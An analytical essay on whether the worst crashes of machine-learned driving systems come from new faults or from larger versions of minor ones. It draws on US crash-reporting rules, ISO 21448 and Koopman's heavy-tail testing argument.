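# Whether the worst failures of learned driving systems are new kinds of failure or larger versions of minor ones

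## How driving systems work and how their failures are recorded

Cars driven by machine-learned software make many small mistakes, such as braking when the road is clear or scraping a gate, and a few severe ones that kill or badly injure people. The question is whether the severe failures are larger versions of the small ones or come from faults that the small ones never revealed.

Whether the worst failures are new kinds of failure or larger versions of minor ones matters because regulators and companies see many small failures and would like to use them to estimate the chance of a large one. Individual crashes don't easily settle the question. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2023, a robotaxi (a taxi with no human driver) dragged a woman along a road in San Francisco. Both crashes can look like either kind of failure, depending on which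 part of the software one examines. Telling the two kinds apart requires some knowledge of how the software works and which failures are publicly recorded.

### From a pedestrian to a brake command

Most driving software splits its work into stages. Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. The car's cameras record her as a patch of pixels. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cluster of points, and its radar measures her distance and speed. Some cars carry only cameras. Many systems also use a detailed map of the street, which helps the software distinguish her from fixed objects such as lamp posts.

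Perception turns these signals into objects using a neural network, a program with millions of numerical settings that engineers fit to labelled examples instead of writing by hand. The network draws a box around the woman and gives each possible label a score, such as 0.7 for pedestrian, 0.2 for cyclist and 0.1 for anything else. It repeats this many times a second. Tracking software then matches the box in each frame to the right box in the previous one and works out her speed and direction from the change in position. If a van hides her for a moment and the match fails, the software may treat her as a new object with no history, and so have no reliable estimate of her speed.

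Prediction forecasts where she will be over the next few seconds. It usually produces several possible paths, such as continuing to cross, stopping or turning back, and gives each a probability. The forecast depends on whether the system has labeled her a pedestrian or a cyclist, since the two move differently. Planning, the last main step, generates possible paths for the car, scores them for collision risk, legality, comfort and progress, and picks the best. A controller turns that path into steering and braking.

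An error at any stage passes down to the next, and a little arithmetic shows how much the surroundings decide what it costs. If the car travels at speed *v*, brakes at a rate *a* after a delay *t*, and starts at a distance *d* from the woman, it reaches her at a speed of

√(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*)),

or stops short if the quantity under the root is negative. At 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) and a firm 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 18 metres to stop, so with no delay it halts two metres short of her. A delay of half a second, wherever in the chain it arises, uses up 6.7 metres, and the car hits her at about 15 miles per hour. Had she been 27 metres away, the same half-second would have ended in an abrupt stop and perhaps an annoyed passenger. That is the simplest case of a severe failure that is a small one made larger.

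Perception is nearly always learned from data. Tracking usually feeds learned detections into a hand-written statistical filter. Engineers once predicted motion by assuming that everybody would keep the same speed and direction, but prediction is now mostly learned. Planning still uses the most hand-written rules, such as those for stopping at red lights, keeping a set distance and responding to a collision, though learned planners are becoming more common. A rule can work as intended and still produce a bad action if the stage before it supplies a wrong description of the street.

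End-to-end systems drop most of these divisions. Engineers train one large network, or several joined ones, on recordings of driving to turn sensor data into a path or a steering command. The system learns to give way to pedestrians, if it does, from many examples of drivers who gave way rather than from a written rule. Some of these systems still produce boxes and labels for engineers to inspect, and a company may keep a hand-written check on the final path. Crash investigators can often find the stage where a staged system went wrong, but an end-to-end system may have no such stage. This makes it harder to establish that a crash and an earlier near miss had the same underlying fault.

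Supporters of the end-to-end approach expect it to cope better with unanticipated scenes. Ed Olson, head of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, argued in Tech Brew that collecting odd situations in advance does not work because new ones keep turning up. He said software that could reason about how people behave would need much less data. He thinks odd human behaviour is harder to handle than odd objects, such as a disco ball carried by a pedestrian. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, made a similar case for end-to-end models, also in Tech Brew. These are hopes from people close to the industry, and neither man supported them with crash figures.

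### Automated driving and driver assistance

US regulators sort driving systems by what the human has to do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, uses the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A driver-assistance system, at Level 2, steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise at all times. An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, does the whole driving task within set limits, and nobody has to watch the road in normal service. At Level 3 a person must still take over when prompted, while at Level 4 the occupants are passengers. NHTSA also classes a prototype with a safety driver as automated if the finished product is meant to drive by itself. The Uber car in Tempe therefore counts as an automated driving system, but a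 privately owned Tesla on Autopilot does not.

The set limits, called the system's operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and places engineers designed the system for. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies, under its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, to identify that domain and certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside it. A car can still end up outside its domain. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a routing error sent a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that the car was not qualified to drive on. It stopped in the right-hand lane. A little over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the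 road below. The truck's two passengers complained of back pain and declined to go to hospital.

Automated cars also depend on remote staff. In remote assistance, staff answer queries from the car's software or guide it when it can't determine what to do, but the software keeps driving. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin, Texas, that happened after remote operators had taken over Tesla robotaxis. One robotaxi drove up a kerb and into a metal fence in July 2025, and the other hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour in January 2026. Both crashes are in the federal crash data, even though a person was driving. The data doesn't include cases where a remote assistant answered a query correctly and the car drove on.

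Human supervision distorts the record further. If a driver-assistance system lets the car drift towards a barrier and the driver steers it back, there is no crash to report, though the owner may complain. Most of the system's small errors go unrecorded for this reason. When a severe crash does happen, both the software and the supervision have usually failed, and it takes an investigation to work out how much each contributed. A driverless car has nobody on board to correct it, so its small mistakes are more likely to become small crashes that the operator has to report. Minor crash counts are therefore a poor way to compare how often driver-assistance and driverless software make mistakes.

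### Crash reports and what they leave out

The main public source of crash reports in the United States is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Under its third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, the order covers a crash if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the first impact and the end of the crash, so a crash still counts if the driver takes over at the last moment. The order also covers crashes in which the car touched nothing, if its steering or braking contributed, or allegedly contributed, to a collision between others. The reporting thresholds differ sharply between the two classes of system.

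| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Driver-assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| An air bag deployed | Report within five days | Report within five days |
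| A vehicle needed a tow | Report within five days | No duty on this ground |
| Property damage probably exceeds $1,000 | Monthly report | No duty on this ground |
| Damage is probably $1,000 or less, but the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | Monthly report | No duty on this ground |

Federal crash data include almost no minor crashes involving driver assistance. They do include minor crashes involving automated systems, but the 2025 amendment added a $1,000 damage threshold, which excludes cases where another driver taps a robotaxi and leaves a scratch, so counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable.

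NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, describes other weaknesses. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the data give crash counts but not crash rates. Most cars with driver assistance are privately owned, and a manufacturer whose cars send back little data may never hear of a crash. A manufacturer with good telemetry reports more crashes because it knows about more of them. First reports may be incomplete or unverified. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold the three fields most useful for comparing the causes of two crashes: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. Tesla had its narratives withheld until 2026, when unredacted versions appeared, according to Engadget.

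The crash file doesn't include mileage, so it can't show on its own whether each mile became riskier. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counted 69 reported Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, but Waymo also put many more cars on the road over that time. California's utilities commission does collect trip and mileage data from robotaxi companies. *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) found that the public versions of Waymo's reports are heavily redacted, although they still include monthly totals for trips, passengers and miles.

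Crash counts also include many crashes that were not software failures. More than 80% of the 2026 crashes in the Los Angeles Times review caused no apparent injury, and in 82 of the 186 the Waymo was standing still. Understanding AI reviewed the 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was hurt or an air bag went off. In 72 of them, someone else ran into the Waymo. Another vehicle hit it from behind in 48, another vehicle hit it from a different direction while it was stopped in 12, and someone ran into it while it was moving in the other 12. The descriptions come from Waymo, and a car that stops in a foolish place can invite a rear-end collision, so the software may have contributed to some of the 72. Still, the crash records as a whole mostly reflect the behavior of human drivers rather than software errors.

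The order leaves out events that stop short of a crash. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists near misses, sensor failures, system shutdowns and remote takeovers among the omissions, and contrasts this with aviation, where pilots and controllers have been able to report close calls in confidence since 1976.

### Disengagements and their replacement

California used to fill part of this gap. From 2014 it required companies with testing permits to report disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) describes the last full set of reports, which covers December 2024 to November 2025. The reports leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and driver-assistance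 systems. The most problematic omission is all driving under deployment permits, meaning the commercial service that carries the public.

The figures also depend on how quickly a company tells its drivers to step in. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog calculated from the same reports that the robotaxi developer Nuro averaged 646 test miles per disengagement, Waymo 19,234 and Amazon's Zoox 60,682 (*New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, 2026). Zoox probably does not drive three times as well as Waymo, and the DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

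California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the new rules the state adopted in April 2026. Companies will report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that disengagement reports mixed safety failures with routine and precautionary takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. A system failure now means a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from doing its part of the driving reliably. This measure is cleaner, but it may miss the errors that matter most here. A network that mislabels a person while every component runs normally has not obviously malfunctioned, and a precautionary takeover may be the only record of the error.

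Under the braking rule as the California DMV proposed it in February 2026, a reportable event is a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, during testing on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The resulting data will include sudden braking for no reason and braking that starts late, but not cases where the car fails to brake at all.

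### Complaints, recalls, investigations and company logs

Anyone can complain to NHTSA about a vehicle. For driver assistance, these complaints are often the only public sign of errors that ended without a crash. They depend on an owner noticing the error, blaming the system and reporting it, and they seldom include data from the car. Robotaxis have no private owners, so the equivalent evidence comes from passengers and bystanders. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports that NHTSA contacted Tesla after videos showed its robotaxis braking erratically and driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA can act on such events without waiting for a collision. In July 2026, it warned developers about driverless cars that drove into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

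A recall filing is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect, and for software the remedy is often an update. These filings are useful because they tie several incidents to one fault. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 over software that let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. It recalled nearly 4,000 in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). But a company usually files after someone has noticed a pattern or after a severe incident. A fault that has caused only one minor incident is unlikely to appear in a recall, so recalls alone make failures seem to repeat more than they do.

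Investigation reports are the most detailed records. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, can obtain a vehicle's logs and publish what the software registered, sometimes second by second. It does this for very few crashes, most of them severe. The public therefore knows in some detail what went wrong inside the software in a handful of crashes that killed or injured people, but hardly ever in minor collisions.

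California requires a recorder that keeps sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision, and operators store far more for their own use, including near misses, remote-assistance sessions and simulated replays. Little of this reaches the public. When someone claims that a severe crash came without warning, the minor-event record (the low-harm events known before the crash) could mean public crash reports, complaints or the company's internal logs. A warning can be missing from the first two but present in the logs, where someone still has to find it. According to Tech Brew, Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data from its fleet is helpful. Motional has built a machine-learning tool to search for that part.

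### The accident pyramid

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury in a workplace there are about 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. These counts can be drawn as a pyramid, with major injuries at the tip and harmless accidents at the base. The pyramid is used to argue that reducing minor accidents will also reduce severe ones. That works only if the two share causes, and the counts alone don't show this, because severe accidents could be rarer than minor ones even if their causes were different. For driving software, the assumption would be that the faults behind needless braking, scraped gates and awkward stops could also kill someone at higher speed or with less room, as with the half-second delay and the woman at the kerb. Much of the base in the public crash reports doesn't fit this assumption. For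 example, when another driver runs into the back of a robotaxi at a red light, the operator can't learn from the crash whether the software would recognise a person lying in the road.

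## What makes a severe failure novel, magnified or a new combination

The accident pyramid is useful only if minor and severe accidents share causes. Two failures of a car can share a trigger, a failure mechanism or both. The trigger is the outside situation in which the failure occurs, and the failure mechanism is the chain of steps inside the system that turns the trigger into a wrong action. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), makes much the same distinction. It covers hazards that arise even though no part of the car has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency-braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The trigger is the set of circumstances that lead to the mistake, and the weakness they expose is the system's poor accuracy at telling signs from vehicles.

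A car can have a weakness for years without it causing harm. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The car drives normally on a straight road. A slower vehicle ahead on a curve triggers the weakness, but even then, whether anyone is in danger depends on the surrounding traffic.

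According to the novelty thesis, severe failures mostly come from triggers or mechanisms that don't appear in the record of minor events. According to the magnification thesis, they mostly come from the same mechanisms as minor events, with higher speed, worse luck or a more vulnerable victim. A new combination is a failure whose parts were each familiar but had not been recorded together. If most severe failures were new combinations, neither thesis would be right. Both theses are claims about most severe failures, so a single crash can't establish either one, however startling it is or however many similar near misses came before it.

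A failure must meet a further condition to count as a new combination, because every crash combines some weather, traffic and hour of the day that nobody has recorded together before. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway, each of which designers should expect. The paper treats the mixture as a special problem only if it is infrequent and the parts together have a new effect on the system. A workable rule is to count a crash as a new combination only if it would not have happened with any one of the parts missing.

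### Novel in what, and novel to whom

A failure can have a new trigger but an old mechanism. *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) retells a story about a self-driving test car that went to Australia and met kangaroos. Its software estimated an animal's distance by assuming that its feet were on the ground, which is often false for a kangaroo. That assumption was in the software before the trip, and a leaping deer might have exposed it at home. A familiar trigger can also set off a new mechanism, as when a car that has safely passed thousands of parked vans fails beside one because a software update changed how it tracks hidden objects.

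Outcomes can also be new, but we can infer little about their causes from this. The first death caused by any system is a new outcome, whatever led to it.

The kangaroo story also shows that both theses, as worded, can be true of the same failure. If that car had crashed badly, a supporter of the novelty thesis could have correctly pointed to the animal, and a supporter of the magnification thesis could have correctly pointed to any earlier occasion when the same assumption gave a wrong distance. The two sides therefore need to agree whether "novel" refers to the trigger or the mechanism before they can settle whether a crash was novel.

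Whether a failure is novel also depends on whose experience counts. It may be new relative to the training data, the company's logs, the public record or the whole industry's experience, and something familiar from one of these may be missing from another. A company may have trained its network on thousands of pictures of flooded roads without any of its cars ever having got into trouble on one. A rival's crash may have made a failure familiar to the industry even though it has never appeared in the company's own logs.

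The purpose determines which of these is relevant. A regulator who wants to use public crash reports to forecast deaths needs those reports to contain the warnings. Someone judging whether the company could have prevented a crash should look at the company's logs, and probably at what its competitors had published.

### A test in ordered questions

The following questions sort a crash, given enough evidence about what happened inside the car.

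1. Did the car's own driving contribute to the crash? If not, the crash has no bearing on either thesis.
2. What were the trigger and the mechanism, in enough detail for an engineer to name a repair? If nobody can establish this, the crash stays unsorted.
3. Which record is the comparison with? Only entries from before the crash count.
4. Does that record include a minor event that gave engineers a reason to make a repair, and would the repair have prevented the severe crash or made it much less severe? If so, the crash is a magnified failure.
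5. If not, does the record include every necessary part of the crash, though never all together? If so, the crash is a new combination.
6. If a necessary part is missing from the record, the crash is novel relative to that record. Is the missing part the trigger, the mechanism or both?

A hypothetical driverless car brushes a bollard at 5 miles per hour and, some months later, hits a pedestrian at 40. It detects obstacles with lidar. To avoid braking for spray and exhaust fumes, its software ignores any object that returns only a few laser points until the object has appeared in 20 successive sweeps, which takes two seconds.

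Suppose that this wait caused both collisions. The thin bollard came into view 4 metres ahead, and at 5 miles per hour the car covers about 4.5 metres in two seconds, so it touched the bollard before it began to brake. The pedestrian, in a dark wet coat, stepped out 35 metres ahead. At 40 miles per hour the car covers nearly 36 metres in two seconds, so it also hit her before it began to brake. Without the wait, and braking at the 5 metres per second squared used earlier, it would have stopped about 3 metres short of her. The crash is a magnified failure because the minor collision gave engineers a reason to remove the wait, and removing it would have saved the pedestrian.

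But a partial repair may prevent the minor event and only lessen the severe one, even when the mechanism is identical. If the engineers had only halved the wait to one second, the car would have stopped well short of the bollard but would still have hit the pedestrian, at about 27 miles per hour instead of 40.

Suppose that the car saw the bollard but brushed it because the software's figure for the car's width left out the wing mirror. Suppose also that the two-second wait was introduced later, in an update issued in the week of the pedestrian crash, and had caused no earlier trouble. Correcting the width would not have protected the pedestrian. These two events having different causes doesn't prove that the crash is novel, since some other minor event might share its mechanism. An investigator would have to search the whole record for late braking or missed objects. If the search finds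 none, the severe crash is novel in its mechanism, although its trigger, a pedestrian crossing the road, is familiar.

In a third version, the car also has cameras that report obstacles independently of the lidar. Low sun sometimes dazzles the cameras for a few seconds. The logs contain hundreds of these moments and hundreds of two-second waits, each harmless because the other type of sensor was working. One evening, both happen at once. ISO calls such a weakness a "multiple-point functional insufficiency", meaning one that leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere in the system.

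| Cause of the bollard contact | Cause of the pedestrian crash | Relative to the company's logs | Relative to public crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second wait | Two-second wait | Magnified | Magnified, if the public report on the bollard describes the wait |
| Mirror left out of the car's width | Two-second wait, with no earlier incident | Novel | Novel |
| Mirror left out of the car's width | Two-second wait and dazzled cameras together | New combination | Novel |

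The dazzled-camera version is also the hardest to judge. Either a shorter wait or better cameras would have prevented the crash, because both faults were necessary. Under the test, it counts as a new combination only because neither fault had yet caused a problem that would have prompted a repair. If the sun dazzles the cameras 1% of the time and the lidar holds back detections of 1% of pedestrians, the two faults should coincide for about one pedestrian in 10,000, assuming they are independent. A careful engineer might therefore classify the crash as magnified, since anyone who had done that calculation beforehand had a reason to act.

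### The problem of description

Whether a crash counts as new depends on how much detail the description includes. A description that specifies the pedestrian's coat, the drizzle and the street lamp matches no earlier crash. Described only as "the car failed to brake for an obstacle", the same crash is a kind of failure as old as automatic braking. Anyone free to choose the wording afterwards can therefore make either thesis true.

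Engineers who catalogue ordinary driving also have to choose how finely to describe it. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, describe recorded drives at two levels. The first is a verbal description, such as "a car overtakes, moves into the lane ahead and slows down". The second adds speeds and distances over time, for example by fitting curves with six adjustable numbers each. They note that the verbal level allows only limited conclusions about how critical a scene was, because a gentle cut-in and a near collision get the same description. Hardly any two drives would match exactly at the numerical level.

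Researchers who study near misses in other industries have no single answer either. The common cause hypothesis is that near misses and accidents come about in the same way. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) tested it in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, using Dutch trains that had passed signals at danger, and found the same patterns of failure causes in accidents and near misses. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) framed it in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* as a claim about similar networks of influencing factors. Two events could easily match by one of these standards and differ by the other. A matching pattern across many events also doesn't show that any particular accident had a forerunner with the same mechanism.

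For driving software, the most useful description of a failure includes only the details that affect which repair would prevent it. People study minor events in order to fix things, so the test is whether a repair for the minor event would have prevented the severe one. If it would have, the two are the same failure for that purpose, however different they look to a bystander. The colour of a pedestrian's coat, for example, matters only if it changed what the sensors returned.

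The criterion should count only repairs that engineers would plausibly have made in response to the minor event, because a company could prevent almost any severe crash by capping its cars at 10 miles per hour. Even with this limit, there may be more than one plausible repair. After the bollard contact, engineers could have taught the software to recognise bollards and exempt them from the two-second wait. That would have repaired the trigger, but the pedestrian would still have been hit. Shortening the wait for every object might have spared her. Whether a crash counts as magnified can therefore depend on how deeply a competent engineer should have looked into the earlier event, and people will disagree about that.

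Repairing learned software often means retraining it on more data, and nobody can be sure beforehand what that will change. Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that such training may not work, and cites a school district's failed attempt to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses. The best check is to replay the sensor data from the severe crash through the repaired software. Companies can do this but outsiders usually can't, so outsiders' answers to the repair question are often educated guesses.

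### Koopman's definition of an edge case

Companies often describe an embarrassing incident as an edge case, which seems to mean that it was novel, but the term has no agreed definition. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and defines an edge case as a rare or novel situation that needs specific design attention. "Novel" covers things like electric scooters, which were new to the streets for a time and then became common. Tech Brew applied the standard of rarity when it reported that robotaxis' trouble with school buses often doesn't count as an edge case, because school buses are relatively common.

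Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, defines an edge case as something under-represented in the training data or missing from it, whether or not it is rare in the world. A common object can qualify if it was absent when and where the company collected its data, such as heavy parkas in data gathered in summer. His team found that an early perception system, apparently not trained in rain or construction zones, had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. School buses can therefore be an edge case for one company and not for another.

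His stop-sign examples show that the objects involved can be ordinary. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs will all be in any decent training set. If the sign is on a fixed pole and a person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The main difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. A high-visibility jacket or a visible construction site may also help to distinguish the cases, but the site may be round a corner. Near schools, a crossing guard's stop paddle means that the car must stay put only when the guard is holding it out, not when it is hanging at the guard's side. A pupil might also be wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it.

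Koopman then goes further, writing that unless there is an equipment defect, a car that makes a mistake "has by definition encountered an edge case", meaning something it was under-trained on. In a footnote, he anticipates objections and attributes them to doubts about whether the training can be improved.

A more basic objection is that if any mistake proves the training was insufficient, then every software mistake is novel to the training data, and calling a particular crash an edge case adds no information. The bollard contact and the pedestrian crash would both be edge cases, whether or not they shared a mechanism. The definition also fits the invented car poorly, because the two-second wait is a hand-written rule that no amount of training data would have removed.

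Under Koopman's definition, an edge case may or may not be new to the record. Suppose a fleet's cars misread hand-held stop signs 40 times, each time creeping forward and then halting without touching anyone. The next time, a car hits the worker holding the sign. All 41 events are edge cases in Koopman's sense, but only the first was new to the company's logs, and the last is a magnified version of the earlier ones. The definition works well for Koopman's own purpose, which is to stop companies from using "edge case" as an excuse. He argues that a potentially severe event is a safety issue even when luck prevents harm.

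It is possible to define novelty to the training data without inferring it from the mistake. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, call a new observation a corner case if and only if

*P*_D(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0,

where *x* is what the sensor recorded, *y* is its correct label, and *P*_D is the distribution of the training data. They separate an unfamiliar object in a familiar scene, such as an aeroplane on the street, from a change to the whole scene, such as fog. Once engineers add the relevant examples to the training set, the case stops being a corner case. The authors point out that an earlier catalogue listed traffic jams as an anomaly, although existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

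Under this definition, a car can still fail in a situation that was well represented in training. Schmidt and colleagues list "risky" scenarios, which were observed in training but can still end in a collision. For example, a child may run out from between parked cars, so the car should drive past them slowly. Koopman could answer that a car that drove too fast had too little training in slowing down, but any mistake could be explained that way.

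A new camera image almost never has an exact copy in the training set, so "approximately zero" needs a rule for how similar an image must be to count as familiar. Schmidt and colleagues estimate similarity in several ways, for example by the distance to the nearest training examples, and then set a cut-off. With a stricter cut-off, more images count as novel. Whether a network makes more errors as that distance grows has to be tested by experiment.

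### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behaviour by the car. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that the standard requires different work for the two hazardous groups. For known hazardous scenarios, developers evaluate the risk explicitly and change the system until the probability of hazardous behaviour is acceptable. They can't do that for unknown ones, so they have to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough.

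The SOTIF standard is usually drawn as a diagram with four areas, and the aim is to shrink the area of unknown hazardous scenarios. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) treats having fewer of these scenarios as lower risk. But Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents how many scenarios it contains, not how dangerous they are, which also depends on how often they occur and how severe their outcomes are. A supporter of the magnification thesis can therefore accept that unknown hazardous scenarios vastly outnumber known ones and still expect most deaths to come from a few known ones that keep recurring.

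"Unknown" in the standard does not mean the same as "novel" in the novelty thesis. ISO notes that a weakness can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle", so the label depends on the date and, in practice, on what the developers have worked out. If they know about a hazard from analysis alone, without any minor event, a severe crash from it would be known in the standard's terms but novel relative to the incident record. Conversely, if a near miss is logged but nobody reads the log, the event is on record while the hazard remains unknown to the developers.

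The standard covers driver assistance as well as automated driving, and its treatment of inattentive drivers helps to classify driver-assistance crashes. In one example, a highway system steers along a wrong path, the driver isn't watching, and the camera meant to detect inattention fails. Harm requires all three conditions. ISO does not count the driver's inattention as a trigger, because it doesn't contribute to the steering error and only removes the chance to correct it. If alert drivers had corrected the same steering error many times before, and those events had given engineers a reason to fix it, the crash is a magnified failure. If steering errors and camera failures had both been recorded before but had caused no harm separately, the crash may be a new combination. Crashes of driverless cars have to be classified by what the system did, including any remote assistance.

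*Coverage Driven Metrics* accepts the standard's approach for hazards that engineers know about or can easily find, but doubts that it is enough for the rest. A system that helps a driver recover from nine out of ten mistakes is a clear gain if it does no harm on the tenth. But a car that drives itself has to handle nearly everything, and there may be so many rare situations that fixing them one at a time barely reduces the total risk.

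## The heavy-tail argument

Engineers usually improve a driving system by driving it until something goes wrong, repairing the fault and driving on. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) quantified the concern that they could keep repairing rare failures without making a car much safer. Koopman's argument against relying on this method has four premises.

1. Dangerous failures come from surprises, meaning situations that the engineers did not think of.
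2. Engineers can't repair a surprise until a car meets it on the road. Test tracks and simulators only reproduce situations that somebody has already imagined.
3. Each repair removes one kind of surprise and leaves the others in place.
4. There are very many kinds. Each is so rare that testing will probably miss it, but together they are common enough to matter.

Koopman's arithmetic depends on the premise about repairs, but he doesn't argue for it. The last premise describes a heavy tail, a distribution in which very many rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total.

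### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Koopman supposes that a critical mishap happens once every 100 million miles. Measuring that rate requires a test several times as long, so he chooses a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He then works through two examples, which can be pictured as two fleets. Each fleet meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, so they look equally safe before the test.

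| | Fleet with 100 kinds of surprise | Fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind arises | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Average appearances of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds that appear at all | Practically all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after repairs | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

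If a kind of surprise arises at a rate *λ* per mile, the chance that it never appears in *T* test miles is e^(−*λT*). Suppose engineers perfectly repair everything that does appear. The rate that remains is then the sum, over all kinds, of

*λ* × e^(−*λT*).

In the fleet with 100,000 kinds, *λT* is 0.01 and e^(−0.01) is about 0.99, so 99% of the original rate remains after the test. Halving the rate would take about 69 billion miles, compared with 69 million for the fleet with 100 kinds.

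About 990 of the 1,000 surprises in the 100,000-kind fleet would be the only one of their kind. Even an operator that studied its internal logs perfectly would have no record of 99% of the kinds that could still occur, and the next dangerous failure would almost certainly be of a kind missing from those logs. In the 100-kind fleet, the next dangerous failure would almost certainly be a repeat, unless engineers had already repaired the fault.

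Real surprises wouldn't all be equally rare. If a fleet got half its surprises from 50 fairly common kinds and half from 50,000 very rare ones, a billion miles of testing and repair would double the distance between surprises to about 2 million miles. A second billion would add only about 20,000 more. Progress would look excellent at first and then nearly stop, which is the "ceiling" in Koopman's name for the problem.

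Koopman was careful in 2018 about whether real roads are like this. His slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and in the abstract of his position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he claims only that such a distribution "could" stop this method from reaching acceptable safety. By 2026 he was more confident, and wrote that the industry had spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many edge cases to catch them all. This is an informed judgement about how the work has gone rather than a measurement of the tail.

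### Many kinds of failure and very severe failures

"Heavy tail" can also describe severity, meaning that a few very bad events account for much of the total harm. A system can have either kind of tail without the other. It could have thousands of rare ways to fail that all end in a scraped bumper, or a single fault that usually does nothing and occasionally kills several people.

Koopman's 2026 essay introduces rare events with a lottery analogy that fits the severity meaning better. Someone who checks a million Powerball tickets will probably see no prize of a million dollars or more, although those prizes matter most to the players. Koopman calls a severe crash an inverse lottery win. He estimates that the odds of dying in a car crash over one mile of driving match the odds of winning the grand prize with three tickets, which works out to about one death per 97 million miles.

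A lottery jackpot comes from the same draw as the losing tickets and differs from them only by luck. If severe crashes were like jackpots, the magnification thesis would be right, because the mechanism that causes them would already be present in thousands of harmless events. The lottery analogy shows that a sample can miss the outcomes that matter most, but not that those outcomes have unfamiliar causes.

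The novelty thesis is about severe failures, so it requires rare kinds of failure to account for much of the severe harm, not just to be numerous. Suppose a company's logs contain 1,000 failures, of which 900 belong to 20 common kinds and the other 100 are each the only one of their kind. Five-sixths of the kinds are therefore rare. If 1% of failures are severe whatever their kind, nine severe failures are of common kinds and one is of a rare kind. Rare kinds account for most of the severe failures only if a failure of a rare kind is more than nine times as likely to be severe as one of a common kind.

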